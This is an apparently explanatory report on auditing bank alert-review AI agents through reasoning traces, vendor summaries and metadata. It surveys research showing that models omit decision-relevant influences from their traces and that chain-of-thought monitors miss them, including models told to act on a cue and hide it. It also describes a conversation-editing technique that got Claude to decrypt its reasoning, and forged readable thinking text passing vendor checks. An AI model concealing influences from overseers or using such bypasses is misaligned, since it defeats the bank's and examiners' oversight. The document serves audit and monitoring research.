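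Even with the text switched on, the "reasoning" part in OpenTelemetry's *GenAI Util*, a Python library, holds a single piece of text, with no field for its author or for whether it is a summary. The library can also upload prompts and responses to outside storage, but by default it queues at most 20 uploads at once and discards new ones when the queue is full. It logs and suppresses upload errors so that they never interrupt the application. This design suits a shopping assistant, but a bank that works through thousands of alerts overnight could lose records while the agent keeps closing alerts.

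The conventions are still in development and have moved to a separate location, according to a notice on OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions*, so some of these details may change.

Reasoning text that reaches the log may still be hard to find on screen. In *Guidance Needed on Reasoning Models Integration for Phoenix*, a user of the tracing tool Phoenix added reasoning text as a custom field and found that it appeared only in the raw data, not in the formatted view of the messages. A developer complained in *Why open ai reasoning content is not parsed into standard content blocks* that the standard format in LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, omitted OpenAI's reasoning text. OpenAI's log viewer once listed GPT-5 responses as having no output. According to *OpenAI GPT5 Responses API Logs Show &lt;no output&gt; Despite Having an Output*, the viewer read only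 the first item of each response, which was an empty reasoning summary. An auditor should therefore look at the raw record before concluding that a bank has no reasoning text.

### The encrypted copy as evidence

In theory, the encrypted copy is the best record a bank gets from a closed vendor. It is created at the time of the decision, and Anthropic's version contains the full reasoning. The bank can't read the copy but can send it back to the vendor.

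The bank could, for instance, resend the stored restaurant conversation, including the encrypted copies of the model's reasoning, and ask why the agent used last year's figures. If everything worked, the model would answer with its old reasoning available. The answer would still be new text, written months later, and the bank could not check it against the trace.

The attempt can also fail without an error. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Preserved thinking*, if the model or account that receives an encrypted block can't use it, the API drops the block and Claude answers without that reasoning. The reply would probably read much the same, but the response lists dropped blocks in a separate field, so a bank that checks this field could find out. If someone has since masked the owner's name in the log, a recent model may reject the whole request.

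The vendor's check covers the encrypted string in a thinking block but not the readable text stored beside it, which limits the check's value as evidence. When a customer sends back a block whose readable field was originally empty, the API ignores any text the customer has put there. Someone could therefore add invented reasoning to the restaurant record a year later, and the block would still pass as genuine Claude output.

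The bank needs the vendor's cooperation to read the actual trace. AWS tells customers who want the full thinking of Claude 4 models to contact their account team. This suggests that some customers can negotiate access for some models, but it is a weak basis for an audit procedure. With OpenAI, a bank must also save the encrypted copy when it arrives. *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses* describes a developer who tried to fetch it later, for a response that OpenAI was storing, and whose request was rejected with an error message.

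Even if a bank can't read the copy, it must protect it as carefully as a readable one. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help article with the same title as the developer guide, points out that thinking blocks can contain private information that is not visible to someone inspecting a transcript. In the restaurant case, this could include the owner's name and the account history. For a more serious alert, it could include the model's view on whether to recommend a suspicious activity report, which the bank must keep confidential.

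The encryption has also had a weakness. Anthropic says a user could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning by editing the conversation before a thinking block. Anthropic regards this as a technique for copying its models and now prevents it for every account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Opus 5.5 and several other models, the restriction applies only to accounts created since August 31, 2026. The rule that ties thinking blocks to one account, partly to protect leaked transcripts, does not cover Opus 5.5. A bank that masks the names in its logs but leaves in the encrypted strings may therefore expose the reasoning in them when it sends the logs to a supplier for debugging.

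Removing personal data properly also removes reasoning from the record. Anthropic advises developers to delete the data, along with every thinking block after the first place the data appears. If the restaurant owner's name first appears in the customer file, at call 2, the bank would have to delete all the reasoning after that point, including the part about the missing figures.

If the bank bought its agent from a supplier, the agent's requests may run through the supplier's account. Only the supplier could then use blocks restricted to that account, and if the bank changed suppliers, it could be left with strings it can't even send back.

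### What the vendor keeps

If the bank can't read its copy of the reasoning, the vendor may still have one. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-detection logs from its main interface for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or safety requires it, and stores the response itself for at least 30 days. It won't necessarily show the reasoning to the customer.

Thirty days is short for this purpose. The bank's quality staff might sample the restaurant alert the following month, and an examiner might ask about it a year or more later. A separate OpenAI service stores whole conversations until the customer deletes them. That would keep the reasoning long enough, but the bank still would not be able to read it.

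Banks have good reasons to want a zero-retention agreement, which keeps customers' financial data from being stored on OpenAI's machines. Under such an agreement, OpenAI does not keep prompts or responses after it has processed a request, as it promises in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), and it overrides any request to store them. But the encrypted copy in the bank's log is then the only copy of the trace, and the bank cannot read it because OpenAI holds the key.

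The zero-retention promise has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child abuse material, and it reserves the right, with written notice, to exclude particular models from zero retention for particular customers. It has also been testing a system that looks for misuse across related requests while the content stays in storage the customer controls. A bank that joined would have to keep more data itself, which could help its auditors review prompts and responses. In the announcement, OpenAI does not offer to show customers the reasoning.

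### What the metadata can prove

Some facts about a response reach the bank whatever happens to the summary. One of the responses posted from the March 2026 fault has no summary, but it still includes the model name, `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11`, and shows that the response was created on March 30 and completed six seconds later. It also lists 302 reasoning tokens out of 391 output tokens and the setting from the request, `concise`. A reader can tell from this alone that the model reasoned, that the developer asked for a summary, and that none came.

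| Metadata | What it can establish in the restaurant case | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning-token count | The model wrote about 4,000 tokens that the bank did not receive | What they said |
| Model version | Which reasoning model closed the alert, and which other alerts it handled | Which summarizer was in use |
| Timestamps | The agent closed the alert after the "no data" result came back | Whether someone edited the record later |
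| Response identifier | Which vendor response the record belongs to | The content, once the vendor has deleted it |
| Summary setting | Whether the bank asked for a summary | Why none arrived |
| Completion status | Whether the response finished or ran into a limit | Whether the decision was sound |

OpenTelemetry recommends recording the model version, the response identifier and the token counts. Its list of standard fields, *Gen AI*, includes a separate count for reasoning tokens but has no field for the summary setting. A bank that wants to prove later that it requested summaries would need to add that field.

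The token count is probably the most useful item, because an auditor can use it to check a label. If the `reasoning` column holds 150 tokens and the vendor reported 4,000, the column does not contain the full trace, despite its name. The same test identifies the 800-token summary as incomplete. With Claude, a checker can roughly estimate the count by subtracting the visible output from the billed output. Progress updates make the estimate slightly less accurate, because Anthropic bills those at full length too.

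A token count for each response is more useful than one total for the alert. Suppose the model produced 1,500 of the 4,000 tokens between the empty result at call 4 and the next tool call. That would suggest that the model had some difficulty with the missing sales figures, though it would not prove that it was writing about them. A checker might pull the file on that basis alone, but a log with only the total would not show how many tokens came at that point.

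## How far a full reasoning trace is from the computation

Even if the restaurant's bank had the full 4,000-token trace, including the words "Last year's will do," a checker would know what the model wrote before it closed the alert, but not whether those words describe what made the model close it.

The computation behind a model's decision consists of the numerical operations that turn the text so far into the next token. An account of the decision is faithful to the extent that it reports what produced the decision. A reasoning trace can fall short by leaving out something that mattered or by including reasoning that made no difference.

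### Why a trace is not a recording

The model writes its trace the same way it writes the case note. Each token takes one forward pass, a run through the model's layers from first to last. Whatever the model works out during that pass exists as numbers, and only one token of text comes out.

The model still needs the trace for hard problems. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes. Within a forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so to build further on a result from a late layer, the model has to write something down and read it on the next pass. A long enough chain of steps must therefore go through the trace. The model may still leave relevant reasoning out of the trace, and nothing guarantees that people can understand what it writes.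 In practice they mostly can, because models learn from human text and tend to use words as people do.

Training does little to make the trace accurate. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* that developers mainly reward reasoning models for correct final answers, so a trace has to be useful but need not be a valid derivation. They trained very small models on school-style maths problems that a program could check step by step. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. More than half of those traces were well formed and had correct arithmetic, and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities. The restaurant trace has a similar flaw. The model correctly divides $85,500 by 21 to get about $4,071, but then compares the result with the wrong year's sales. Puduppully and colleagues did not measure faithfulness,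 and commercial models are much larger than the ones they trained.

Researchers test separately whether the trace mentions what influenced the decision, whether the answer depends on the trace, and whether a reader can use the trace to catch errors. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that evidence that a trace is faithful does not show that a reader can use it, and vice versa. For example, the restaurant trace could omit a remark that tipped the decision and still let a checker see the out-of-date sales figure.

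### The hint experiment

Most of the evidence on omissions comes from one kind of experiment. METR (2025), an independent evaluator of AI models, describes Anthropic's version in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*:

1. Ask the model a set of multiple-choice questions and keep the ones it gets wrong.
2. Ask those questions again with a clue that gives away the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks it is A.
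3. Pick out the questions the model now gets right, presumably because of the clue.
4. Have another language model check whether the trace mentions the clue. The share of traces that do is the faithfulness score.

A bank could run the restaurant alert a few hundred times, adding a line to the customer file in half the runs that says the owner is a friend of the branch manager. If the agent closes the alert more often in those runs, the line had an effect. If the friendship appears in none of the traces, they are missing part of the reason the agent closed the alert.

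In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25% of the hints that had changed its answers, and the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. Young (2026) reports these figures in *Lie to Me* and adds that the traces without an acknowledgement were longer than those with one, so a trace's length is not evidence that it is complete.

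Some of the omissions may be lucky guesses. When METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same 198 science questions twice without any clue, the model got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. Anthropic's 2025 paper corrects for guessing evenly among all the options, but a model that has ruled out two of the four will guess right more often.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, so Anthropic's low figures do not hold for every model. The rates also depend on who or what judges whether a trace acknowledges a hint. Three automatic methods applied to the same 10,276 answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

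Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements of the hints in about 87.5% of traces but only about 28.6% of visible answers. Keyword counts are crude, but a gap that wide is a problem for a bank that saves the case note as its "reasoning", because the note is a visible answer.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) used 2,500 synthetic loan applications, which are closer to bank files than exam questions are. It varied one detail at a time to find details that shifted approvals but were rarely given by the model as a reason. In one pair of applications, a single sentence about the applicant's religion reversed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The model cited the same debt-to-income ratio both times, once as an insurmountable problem and once as outweighed by good credit. Overall, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more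 often, and it cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

Most of the effects were about this small, but two of Google's Gemma models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone. How well a restaurant owner's explanation of the cash deposits is written could likewise affect a model's judgment.

### Cues that arrive in passing or through a tool

In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Stickland (2026) gave seven models everyday choices, such as which flight to book, and added an irrelevant detail, such as criticism of one airline's labour practices. In one version, the user mentioned the detail in passing. In the other, the user told the model to act on it and hide that it had. A monitor built on GPT-5, given the detail to look for, then read the reasoning behind each changed choice.

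The monitor detected the detail's influence in 62% of cases when the user had ordered the model to hide it, but in only 16% when the user had mentioned it in passing. A model tends to mention an order to hide something in its trace, but a passing remark can change the answer without being mentioned. The detection rate also varied widely by task. When the models had to choose a software library for a coding job, the monitor detected 93% of the passing remarks that changed the choice.

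Duzan and Stickland also tested the everyday choices with a standing instruction to base the analysis on practical factors. Detection fell to 5%, though the models changed their choices almost as often as before. Banks give their agents similar instructions, such as to stick to the evidence and avoid speculation. These instructions may keep an influence out of the reasons stated in the trace without removing its effect on the agent's choices.

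An alert agent gets most of its material through tool calls. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...* (2026), Gema, Rajani and colleagues tested how this affects what the reasoning trace records. They took texts that revealed a preference, such as a political leaning, and placed the same text either in the user's message or in a tool result. Some texts stated the preference outright, while others were raw emails or notes from which the model had to infer it. When an answer followed the preference, they used a judge model to check whether the trace recorded a decision to do so.

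All 15 models recorded a decision to act on the preference less often when the text came through a tool instead of a user message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models. The test is demanding because a trace fails if it mentions the preference but never records a decision to act on it.

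Gema and colleagues then told the models to attribute all relevant information to its source and to state how it had shaped the answer. They measured how often an answer followed the preference when the trace contained no decision to follow it. The difference between the two channels narrowed on seven models and widened on four, and some of the narrowing came from worse reporting of user messages. A bank therefore cannot rely on such an instruction to fix the problem.

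The experiment used one scripted tool call, and a reader's politics is not much like a sales record. In the restaurant case, the nearest equivalent to the reader's politics would be a relationship manager's note in the customer file, such as "valued client, please avoid unnecessary queries". The agent would receive the note at call 2 and could follow it, close the alert, and write a trace entirely about turnover.

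These studies did not all examine the same kind of text:

| Study | Models | Text the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 paper | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 | Full traces |
| METR | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Qwen 3 | Full traces, by METR's account |
| Young | 12 open-weight models | Full traces, and visible answers separately |
| Gema and colleagues | 15 open-weight models | Full traces |
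| Duzan and Stickland | Four models from other developers | Full traces |
| Duzan and Stickland | Three Claude 4.5 models | Vendor summaries |
| Arcuschin and colleagues | Seven models, some without a separate trace | Reasoning text, at least partly in visible answers |

When the monitor found no sign of the airline remark in the Claude 4.5 results, the model may never have written it down, or the summarizer may have dropped it. Summarizing can't explain the whole result, because detection fell to between 2% and 7% under the instruction to focus on practical factors on all seven models, including the four with full traces.

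### Whether the answer depends on the trace

A trace can mention all the relevant considerations and still have little influence on the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from a prompt to an answer, one through the trace and one that bypasses it. If the second route is enough to produce the answer, the trace may only justify what the model would have said anyway.

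Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tested how much a model's answer depends on its reasoning trace. They stopped three open-weight models after each sentence of reasoning on mathematics, logic and science problems, made them answer immediately, and compared each answer with the one given after the full trace. The final answer usually emerged in one abrupt step, on average nearer the middle of the trace than the end. A Gemma model typically reached it after 13–23% of the trace, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%.

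Much of the text after that point looked like careful rechecking, but it hardly changed the answer. In a further test on gpt-oss-20b, the researchers altered a fifth of the numbers in one part of the trace. The model kept its original answer in 61% of runs when the altered numbers came before the turning point, and in 95% when they came after it. So the early part of a trace can affect the answer, but a line such as "Let me double-check the turnover" near the end is much weaker evidence of a check that could have changed the outcome.

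*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that a model reading a finished chain of reasoning mostly follows whatever answer the text states outright. This complicates tests that alter a trace, because changing numbers late in the trace may make little difference simply because the answer is still written there. Cutting the trace avoids part of this problem. Scalena and colleagues also left out problems that the models could already solve without a trace, where the answer would presumably depend on the trace even less.

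### METR's case for reading traces anyway

METR accepts that traces leave things out but thinks this matters less than the hint experiments suggest. It treats the trace as a tool the model uses when it needs one, so the trace should be most informative about work the model cannot do without it. Anthropic's hints were so simple that a model could take in the answer during a single forward pass, so it had no need to write about them.

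METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. Some gave the answer directly, while others required doing arithmetic or solving a riddle in an email exchange. METR attached them to maths problems that the models could not solve. The answers were whole numbers, which made lucky guesses unlikely. In 21,272 runs, the clue was too hard for the model to use without a reasoning trace. METR found only three of these runs in which the model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed how it had worked it out.

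METR used a relaxed standard here, under which a trace would pass if it contained every major step, even if it claimed the numbers had come in a dream. When METR required the models to acknowledge the clue, they often failed to, even on hard clues. The relaxed standard is good enough for some audit purposes. For example, a checker who sees last year's sales figure in the restaurant calculation has found the error, whatever the model wrote about why it used that figure.

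METR also had OpenAI's o3 read the traces without seeing the clues. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. This is impressive, but detection was somewhat easier in this task because a trace that reaches the right answer to a very hard maths problem without solving it looks odd. In a bank's trace, a line such as "Deposits are consistent with turnover" looks the same whether or not something else influenced the decision. METR concedes that a trace may show no sign of a simple influence, such as a protected characteristic on a résumé.

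Duzan and Stickland tested the same idea by making their airline remark harder to use. They replaced it with a chain of facts: one company operates the airline, another handles its baggage, and the baggage company was fined for withholding overtime pay. The model had to connect these facts before they could affect its choice. Detection rose from 12% to 51%, which still left about half the cases undetected. Most models needed the trace for chains of six links, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 needed it only at around 15. If stronger models can do more in a single pass, fewer tasks will force them to write their reasoning down.

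Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. A model may need its trace to solve a problem and still not report every detail that affected the answer. They gave models difficult thyroid cases, removed one fact about the patient at a time, and sampled 1,000 or more traces for each version. If *p*<sub>1</sub> is the share of correct answers with the fact and *p*<sub>0</sub> the share without it, the fact influenced at least this fraction of the correct answers:

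*R* = (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>) / *p*<sub>1</sub>

If a model is right in 50 of 100 runs with the fact and 40 of 100 without it, then *R* is (50 − 40)/50, or 20%. If fewer than 20% of the traces behind correct answers use the fact, some of them leave out a fact that influenced the answer.

The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the open-weight model Qwen3-8B's correct answers, and a field about the hormone thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The full traces almost never included either as a factor. Without a trace, the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis, so it could not have chosen the answer first and then used the trace to justify it.

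A follow-up test suggested that these two facts worked mostly through the reasoning itself, perhaps by slightly influencing many steps. Bürger and colleagues expect a trace to reveal a factor reliably only if the model has to devote many consecutive steps to it. They have not tested this, and their largest model had 31 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards.

Even a complete trace is useful only if its reader can assess it competently. Li and colleagues asked a jury of three language models to assess other models' analyses of security flaws in code. The jury had the code, the trace, the answer and a correct reference answer. It was right on 42% of the main model's analyses, less than the 53% it would have scored by calling every analysis correct. Two people given the same material agreed moderately well. A bank that wants one model to check another's traces should first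 test the checking model on cases with known errors.

### What kind of task is alert review?

None of these studies used money-laundering alerts, so the answer for the restaurant alert has to come from what the task requires. That alert needs six tool calls but very little step-by-step reasoning. The model divides one number by another, compares the result with a sales figure and chooses one of three dispositions. A current model could probably do all of this without writing out the steps once it had the tool results. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found signs of empty reasoning steps on several tests with simple answers, but not on two that required heavy computation. The restaurant alert looks more like the simple tests.

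Other alerts require a model to keep track of intermediate results, much as METR's harder clues did. If a model had to follow money through eight accounts and three shell companies, its trace would probably show how it linked the accounts. According to Bürger and colleagues' argument, the trace could still omit the effect of the customer's nationality or the manager's note, because neither requires much reasoning.

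A bank can therefore rely more on what a trace contains than on what it omits. The words "No sales figures for this year" in the restaurant trace would be good evidence that the model had detected the missing figures, and those words became part of its input for the next steps. If the trace did not mention the manager's note, that would be only weak evidence that the note had no effect.

A bank could test how much its agent's decisions depend on the trace by rerunning old alerts with reasoning switched off and comparing the dispositions. This may be possible with an open-weight model, but not with Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. With any model, the bank can remove the manager's note, rerun the alert a few hundred times and count the closures, which requires no trace.

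## How far the summary is from the full trace

A vendor summary in an audit log can lack a factor either because the model never wrote it down or because the summarizer dropped it. Summary fidelity is the degree to which a summary keeps what the full trace contains and adds nothing to it, so it covers only errors the summarizer makes. A summary can have perfect fidelity to a trace that leaves out the real reason for the decision.

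### Omission, addition, and changes of order or certainty

After the restaurant agent's fourth tool call, the invented trace contains these points, in order: there are no sales figures for this year, the agent could stop and ask, last year's figures will do, and the deposits average about $4,071 a day. A summarizer could distort this passage in several ways.

| Error | Possible summary | What a checker may wrongly believe |
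|---|---|---|
| Omission | "I'm comparing the deposits with the restaurant's turnover." | The agent had current figures |
| Addition | "I considered whether the deposits were structured and ruled it out." | The agent asked why the deposits stopped short of $10,000 |
| Change of certainty | "Last year's sales confirm that the deposits are normal." | The agent tested its assumption |
| Change of order | "The deposits average $4,071 a day, which fits last year's sales, so I don't need this year's." | The agent did the comparison first and only then decided to go without current figures |

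The omission is hard to fault because every word of that summary is true. Some additions are easier to catch than others. If the summary mentioned a seventh tool call, a checker could see the mistake by looking at the list of six, but the checker would have nothing to compare an invented thought with.

Summaries misstate certainty often enough that *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes six questions about it in its checklist for grading them. One is whether the summary drops words such as "may" or "suggests", and another is whether it presents a hypothesis as an established fact. A summary that used "confirm" for the shortcut "Last year's will do" would present it as established fact.

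Scalena and colleagues found that once a model has settled on an answer, the text that follows hardly changes it. The order of steps in a summary therefore matters, because moving a late check to the front makes it look like a reason for the answer when it was an afterthought.

Researchers usually measure omission and addition by splitting both texts into separate points. Recall is the share of the trace's points that the summary keeps, and precision is the share of the summary's points that appear in the trace. Suppose the summary of the restaurant passage is only "The deposits average about $4,071 a day." It keeps one of the passage's four points and adds nothing, so its recall is 25% and its precision is 100%. The summary "No sales figures for this year, so I'm using last year's" has a recall of 50%. Simple recall counts every point equally, so this score is only twice as high, but the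 difference matters much more to a checker because the missing figures are the weak point of the closure. Neither measure detects a change of order, and a change of certainty shows up only if the person or program scoring the summary treats an overstated point as wrong.

### What vendors train and test summarizers for

OpenAI has published some test results for its summarizers in the system cards (safety reports) that it releases with new models. In the card for o1, OpenAI (2024) said it had trained the summarizer to avoid disallowed content, meaning content its policies forbid. It then ran two tests. In the first, it sent o1-preview a standard set of requests that a model should refuse. In 0.06% of responses, the summary contained disallowed content but the answer did not. In the second, it looked for training data that the summaries had copied improperly and found none.

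The card for o3 and o4-mini reports a single figure for the summarizer used with both models (OpenAI, 2025). On requests that a model should refuse, the summarizer scored 0.95 on `not_unsafe`, the share of outputs that do not violate OpenAI's policies.

OpenAI has since replaced all of these models, but the results show what it considered worth measuring. All three tests measure safety, so an empty summary would pass them. So would "I'm comparing the deposits with the restaurant's turnover," whether or not the full trace included that comparison.

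OpenAI had good reason to test the summarizer for safety, since it kept unfiltered text away from users. But training a summarizer to leave certain things out can make its summaries less faithful to the full trace. A money-laundering file contains many references to evading reporting thresholds, and a summarizer trained this way might describe them vaguely where an auditor wants detail. OpenAI's published tests would not show whether this happens.

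Anthropic claims that summaries preserve the key ideas. This claim is at least about fidelity, but Anthropic's guide gives no figure for it and does not define "key". None of the three main vendors seems to have published a fidelity score for its summarizer, though they may well have measured it privately.

In the sample in Anthropic's guide, the model finds the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462, and the summary includes every line of the division. That is encouraging but limited evidence, because everyone would agree on the key ideas in a problem like that. In the restaurant case, a compliance officer would count the missing sales figures among the key ideas, but a general-purpose summarizer could easily treat them as a minor detail before the calculation.

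The summarizer also works before it is clear which parts of the trace will matter. In the restaurant case, the summary of the passage about the missing figures arrives with the fifth tool call, before the model has written its closing note and before anything has shown that the decision will depend on last year's figures. A similar problem may occur within a single response. Anthropic says that summarizing adds minimal delay and that summaries can stream as they arrive, which suggests that the summarizer starts before the trace is finished.

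### How much summaries leave out

The closest published measurement comes from *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (Cao and Xie, 2026), which had the different purpose of helping small open-weight models work longer on maths problems and puzzles without losing track. Cao and Xie stopped the reasoning model about every 4,000 tokens, had a separate model replace most of those tokens with a summary of at most 512, and let the reasoning model continue from there.

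Cao and Xie tested the summaries on 512 stretches of reasoning for each type of task. Fixed programs extracted individual items from the reasoning and from the summary and compared them. An item in the summary counted as wrong if the reasoning did not contain it or contradicted it. They ran the test with an off-the-shelf summarizer and again after training it.

| Task | Items kept, before training | Wrong items, before training | Items kept, after training | Wrong items, after training |
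|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 4-billion-parameter model | 22% | 29.5% | 27% | 6.8% |
| Maths, 1.5-billion-parameter model | 23% | 31.6% | 24% | 15.5% |
| Zebra (logic puzzles) | 23% | 20.7% | 38% | 6.7% |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzles) | 53% | 3.3% | 59% | 0.9% |
| Futoshiki (number grids) | 33% | 12.3% | 57% | 2.4% |

Before training, the summaries of mathematical reasoning kept less than a quarter of the items, and nearly a third of what they contained was wrong. The summarizers were very small by commercial standards, and in four of the five settings more than 60% of their summaries hit the length limit. The wrong items are harder to excuse than the missing ones, because a summary an eighth as long as the original has to leave something out, and much of any trace is rechecking that nobody would miss.

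The effect of training is probably more relevant to vendor summaries than the scores. Cao and Xie rewarded the summarizer when the reasoning model's predictions of what came next were about the same after reading the summary as after reading the full text, and penalized it for running into the length limit. Although they never rewarded accuracy, the share of wrong items fell by at least half on every task. A summarizer trained on the length penalty alone learned to write very short summaries, with a median of 139 tokens, and the reasoning model's score on a set of competition maths problems fell to 48.1%, from 55.3% with the untrained summarizer.

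In that system, a bad summary causes visible damage because the reasoning model has to work from it. The restaurant agent doesn't use the vendor's summaries, so it would work equally well if every summary in the log were wrong, and no error would prompt the vendor or the bank to investigate.

The choice of model to write the summary can also matter. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) tested an agent on 25 software-repair tasks while it worked from summaries of its own history. The agent solved 53.3% of the tasks when it wrote the summaries itself, 37.3% when Qwen3.5-9B wrote them, and 28.0% when Gemma-4-12B did. When the setup combined summaries with another way of compressing the history, the choice made little difference. The agent then solved 68.0% with its own summaries, 62.7% with Qwen's and 66.7% with Gemma's. So a summary written by a separate model can lose a lot, but the test was small,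 and the loss depends on what else the reader of the summary has. Anthropic also uses a separate model to write summaries, but does not say how capable it is.

Larger models are much better at summarizing, at least when the text is a conversation. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,800 conversations, from short chats to long meetings. Another model listed the key facts of each conversation, and people settled the doubtful ones. GPT-5's summaries included 81.7% of the key facts, and the conversations supported 96.4% of the statements in them. For GPT-4.1-nano, a small and cheap model, the figures were 42.6% and 93.4%.

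GPT-5 and GPT-4.1-nano differed almost entirely in how much they left out. GPT-5 dropped about 18% of the key facts and GPT-4.1-nano about 57%, while about 4% and 7% of their statements were unsupported. On meetings, which averaged around 10,000 tokens, GPT-5 kept 80.7% of the key facts and GPT-4.1-nano kept 20.9%. Models that reasoned before writing generally kept more key facts than models that did not, but were no more accurate. A summarizer that has to keep up with a live trace probably has little time to reason first.

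These numbers could be too high or too low for reasoning traces. Models newer than GPT-5 presumably summarize better, but a trace may contain abandoned calculations and changes of mind, which a conversation usually doesn't, and the summarizer has to decide which of those to keep.

Omissions are also the errors that readers are least likely to notice. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read chains of reasoning with planted flaws. In 27.5% of the trials where the flaw was an omission, they missed it and still reported high trust in the model or agreement with it. The figure was 14.5% for contradictions and 13.0% for invented content. Many readers would probably miss the omission in the restaurant summary too, unless they also looked at the result of call 4.

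### Changes of certainty and order

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) provides the largest body of evidence on a closely related error, in which a summary makes a finding broader than the original. Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 model-written summaries with the original scientific texts. They looked for three kinds of change: dropping a quantity, so that a result about some patients becomes one about patients in general; changing a result from the past tense to the present; and turning a finding into a recommendation.

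DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. The odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in experts' summaries of the same medical articles. Explicitly asking the models to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds relative to a plain request for a summary. Reducing the randomness of the model's output to zero made overgeneralization considerably less common, but a bank can't change that setting in a vendor's summarizer.

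Not all models had the problem. Claude models had it least often, and their summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in this respect. All the models are now old, and some changes of tense are harmless.

In the restaurant case, a change of tense could mislead a reader who didn't notice it. "Last year's takings covered deposits of this size" correctly describes an old figure. Changing it to "The restaurant's takings cover deposits of this size" would make it a claim about the present, for which the agent has no data.

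There is little evidence on how vendor summaries differ from the full traces. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) found that hidden traces were qualitatively more detailed than the vendors' summaries of them, but this does not show how often the summaries were wrong.

### Summaries that describe checking

A phrase such as "verifying the turnover" in a summary may not mean that the agent verified anything. Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) tested something similar on real vendor summaries in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*. They gave GPT-5.5 the details of 1,000 academic papers and asked for 20 relevant references for each, once at low reasoning effort and once at high. They looked up the references in bibliographic databases and used a model judge to score each summary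 for signs of caution and checking, such as doubts about whether a publication existed or attention to its authors and title.

At high effort, the share of references that Mobini and colleagues could verify rose from 78.3% to 84.8%, the median summary grew from 74 to 248 words, and the summaries described more checking of every kind. But within each effort setting, papers whose summaries described more checking did not consistently have better references, so someone reading a single summary could not have used those descriptions to tell a good reference list from a bad one.

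GPT-5.5 had no search tools in this experiment, so it could only check details against its own memory. Longer summaries were also much more likely to describe checks. At high effort, about 34% of summaries of 51 to 100 tokens described checks on bibliographic details, compared with 94% of those above 600 tokens. A bank's agent might therefore appear to become more careful just because the vendor told its summarizer to write more.

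Mobini and colleagues could not see the full traces, so the mismatch could come from the trace, the summarizer, or both. The source hardly matters to the bank, because a line in the restaurant log about verifying turnover deserves weight only if a tool call supports it. The tool call for this year's turnover returned no data.

They also describe a study by Algaba and others of five open-weight models whose full traces were available. It compared how well different texts helped to rank a model's answers by their likelihood of being correct. Summaries provided most of the information that the full traces did when the original prompt was left out, but added little when it was included. A checker at the bank is closer to having the prompt, because a good log already contains the alert, the six queries and their results. A low-fidelity summary therefore does less harm when the checker is judging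 whether the agent was right to close the alert, but the prompt doesn't show why the agent closed it.

### Whether people judge better with the full trace

If a summary loses so much, people who read the full trace should be better at spotting a model's mistakes. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with high-school graduates and hard questions in maths, physics and chemistry. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong. Groups of 25 saw either the answer alone, the answer with the full trace, or the answer with a summary of the trace by GPT-4o-mini.

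| What participants saw | Judgments that were right | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.8% | 60.9% | about 47% |
| Answer and summary | 56.2% | 64.6% | about 48% |
| Answer and full trace | 60.4% | 76.0% | about 45% |

Palod and colleagues report the first two columns of figures, and the last can be calculated from them because half of the answers were wrong. The full trace raised the share of right judgments only because people accepted more of the answers. They were no better at rejecting the wrong ones. With groups this small, differences of two or three points are not meaningful, though a large benefit from the trace would probably have shown up.

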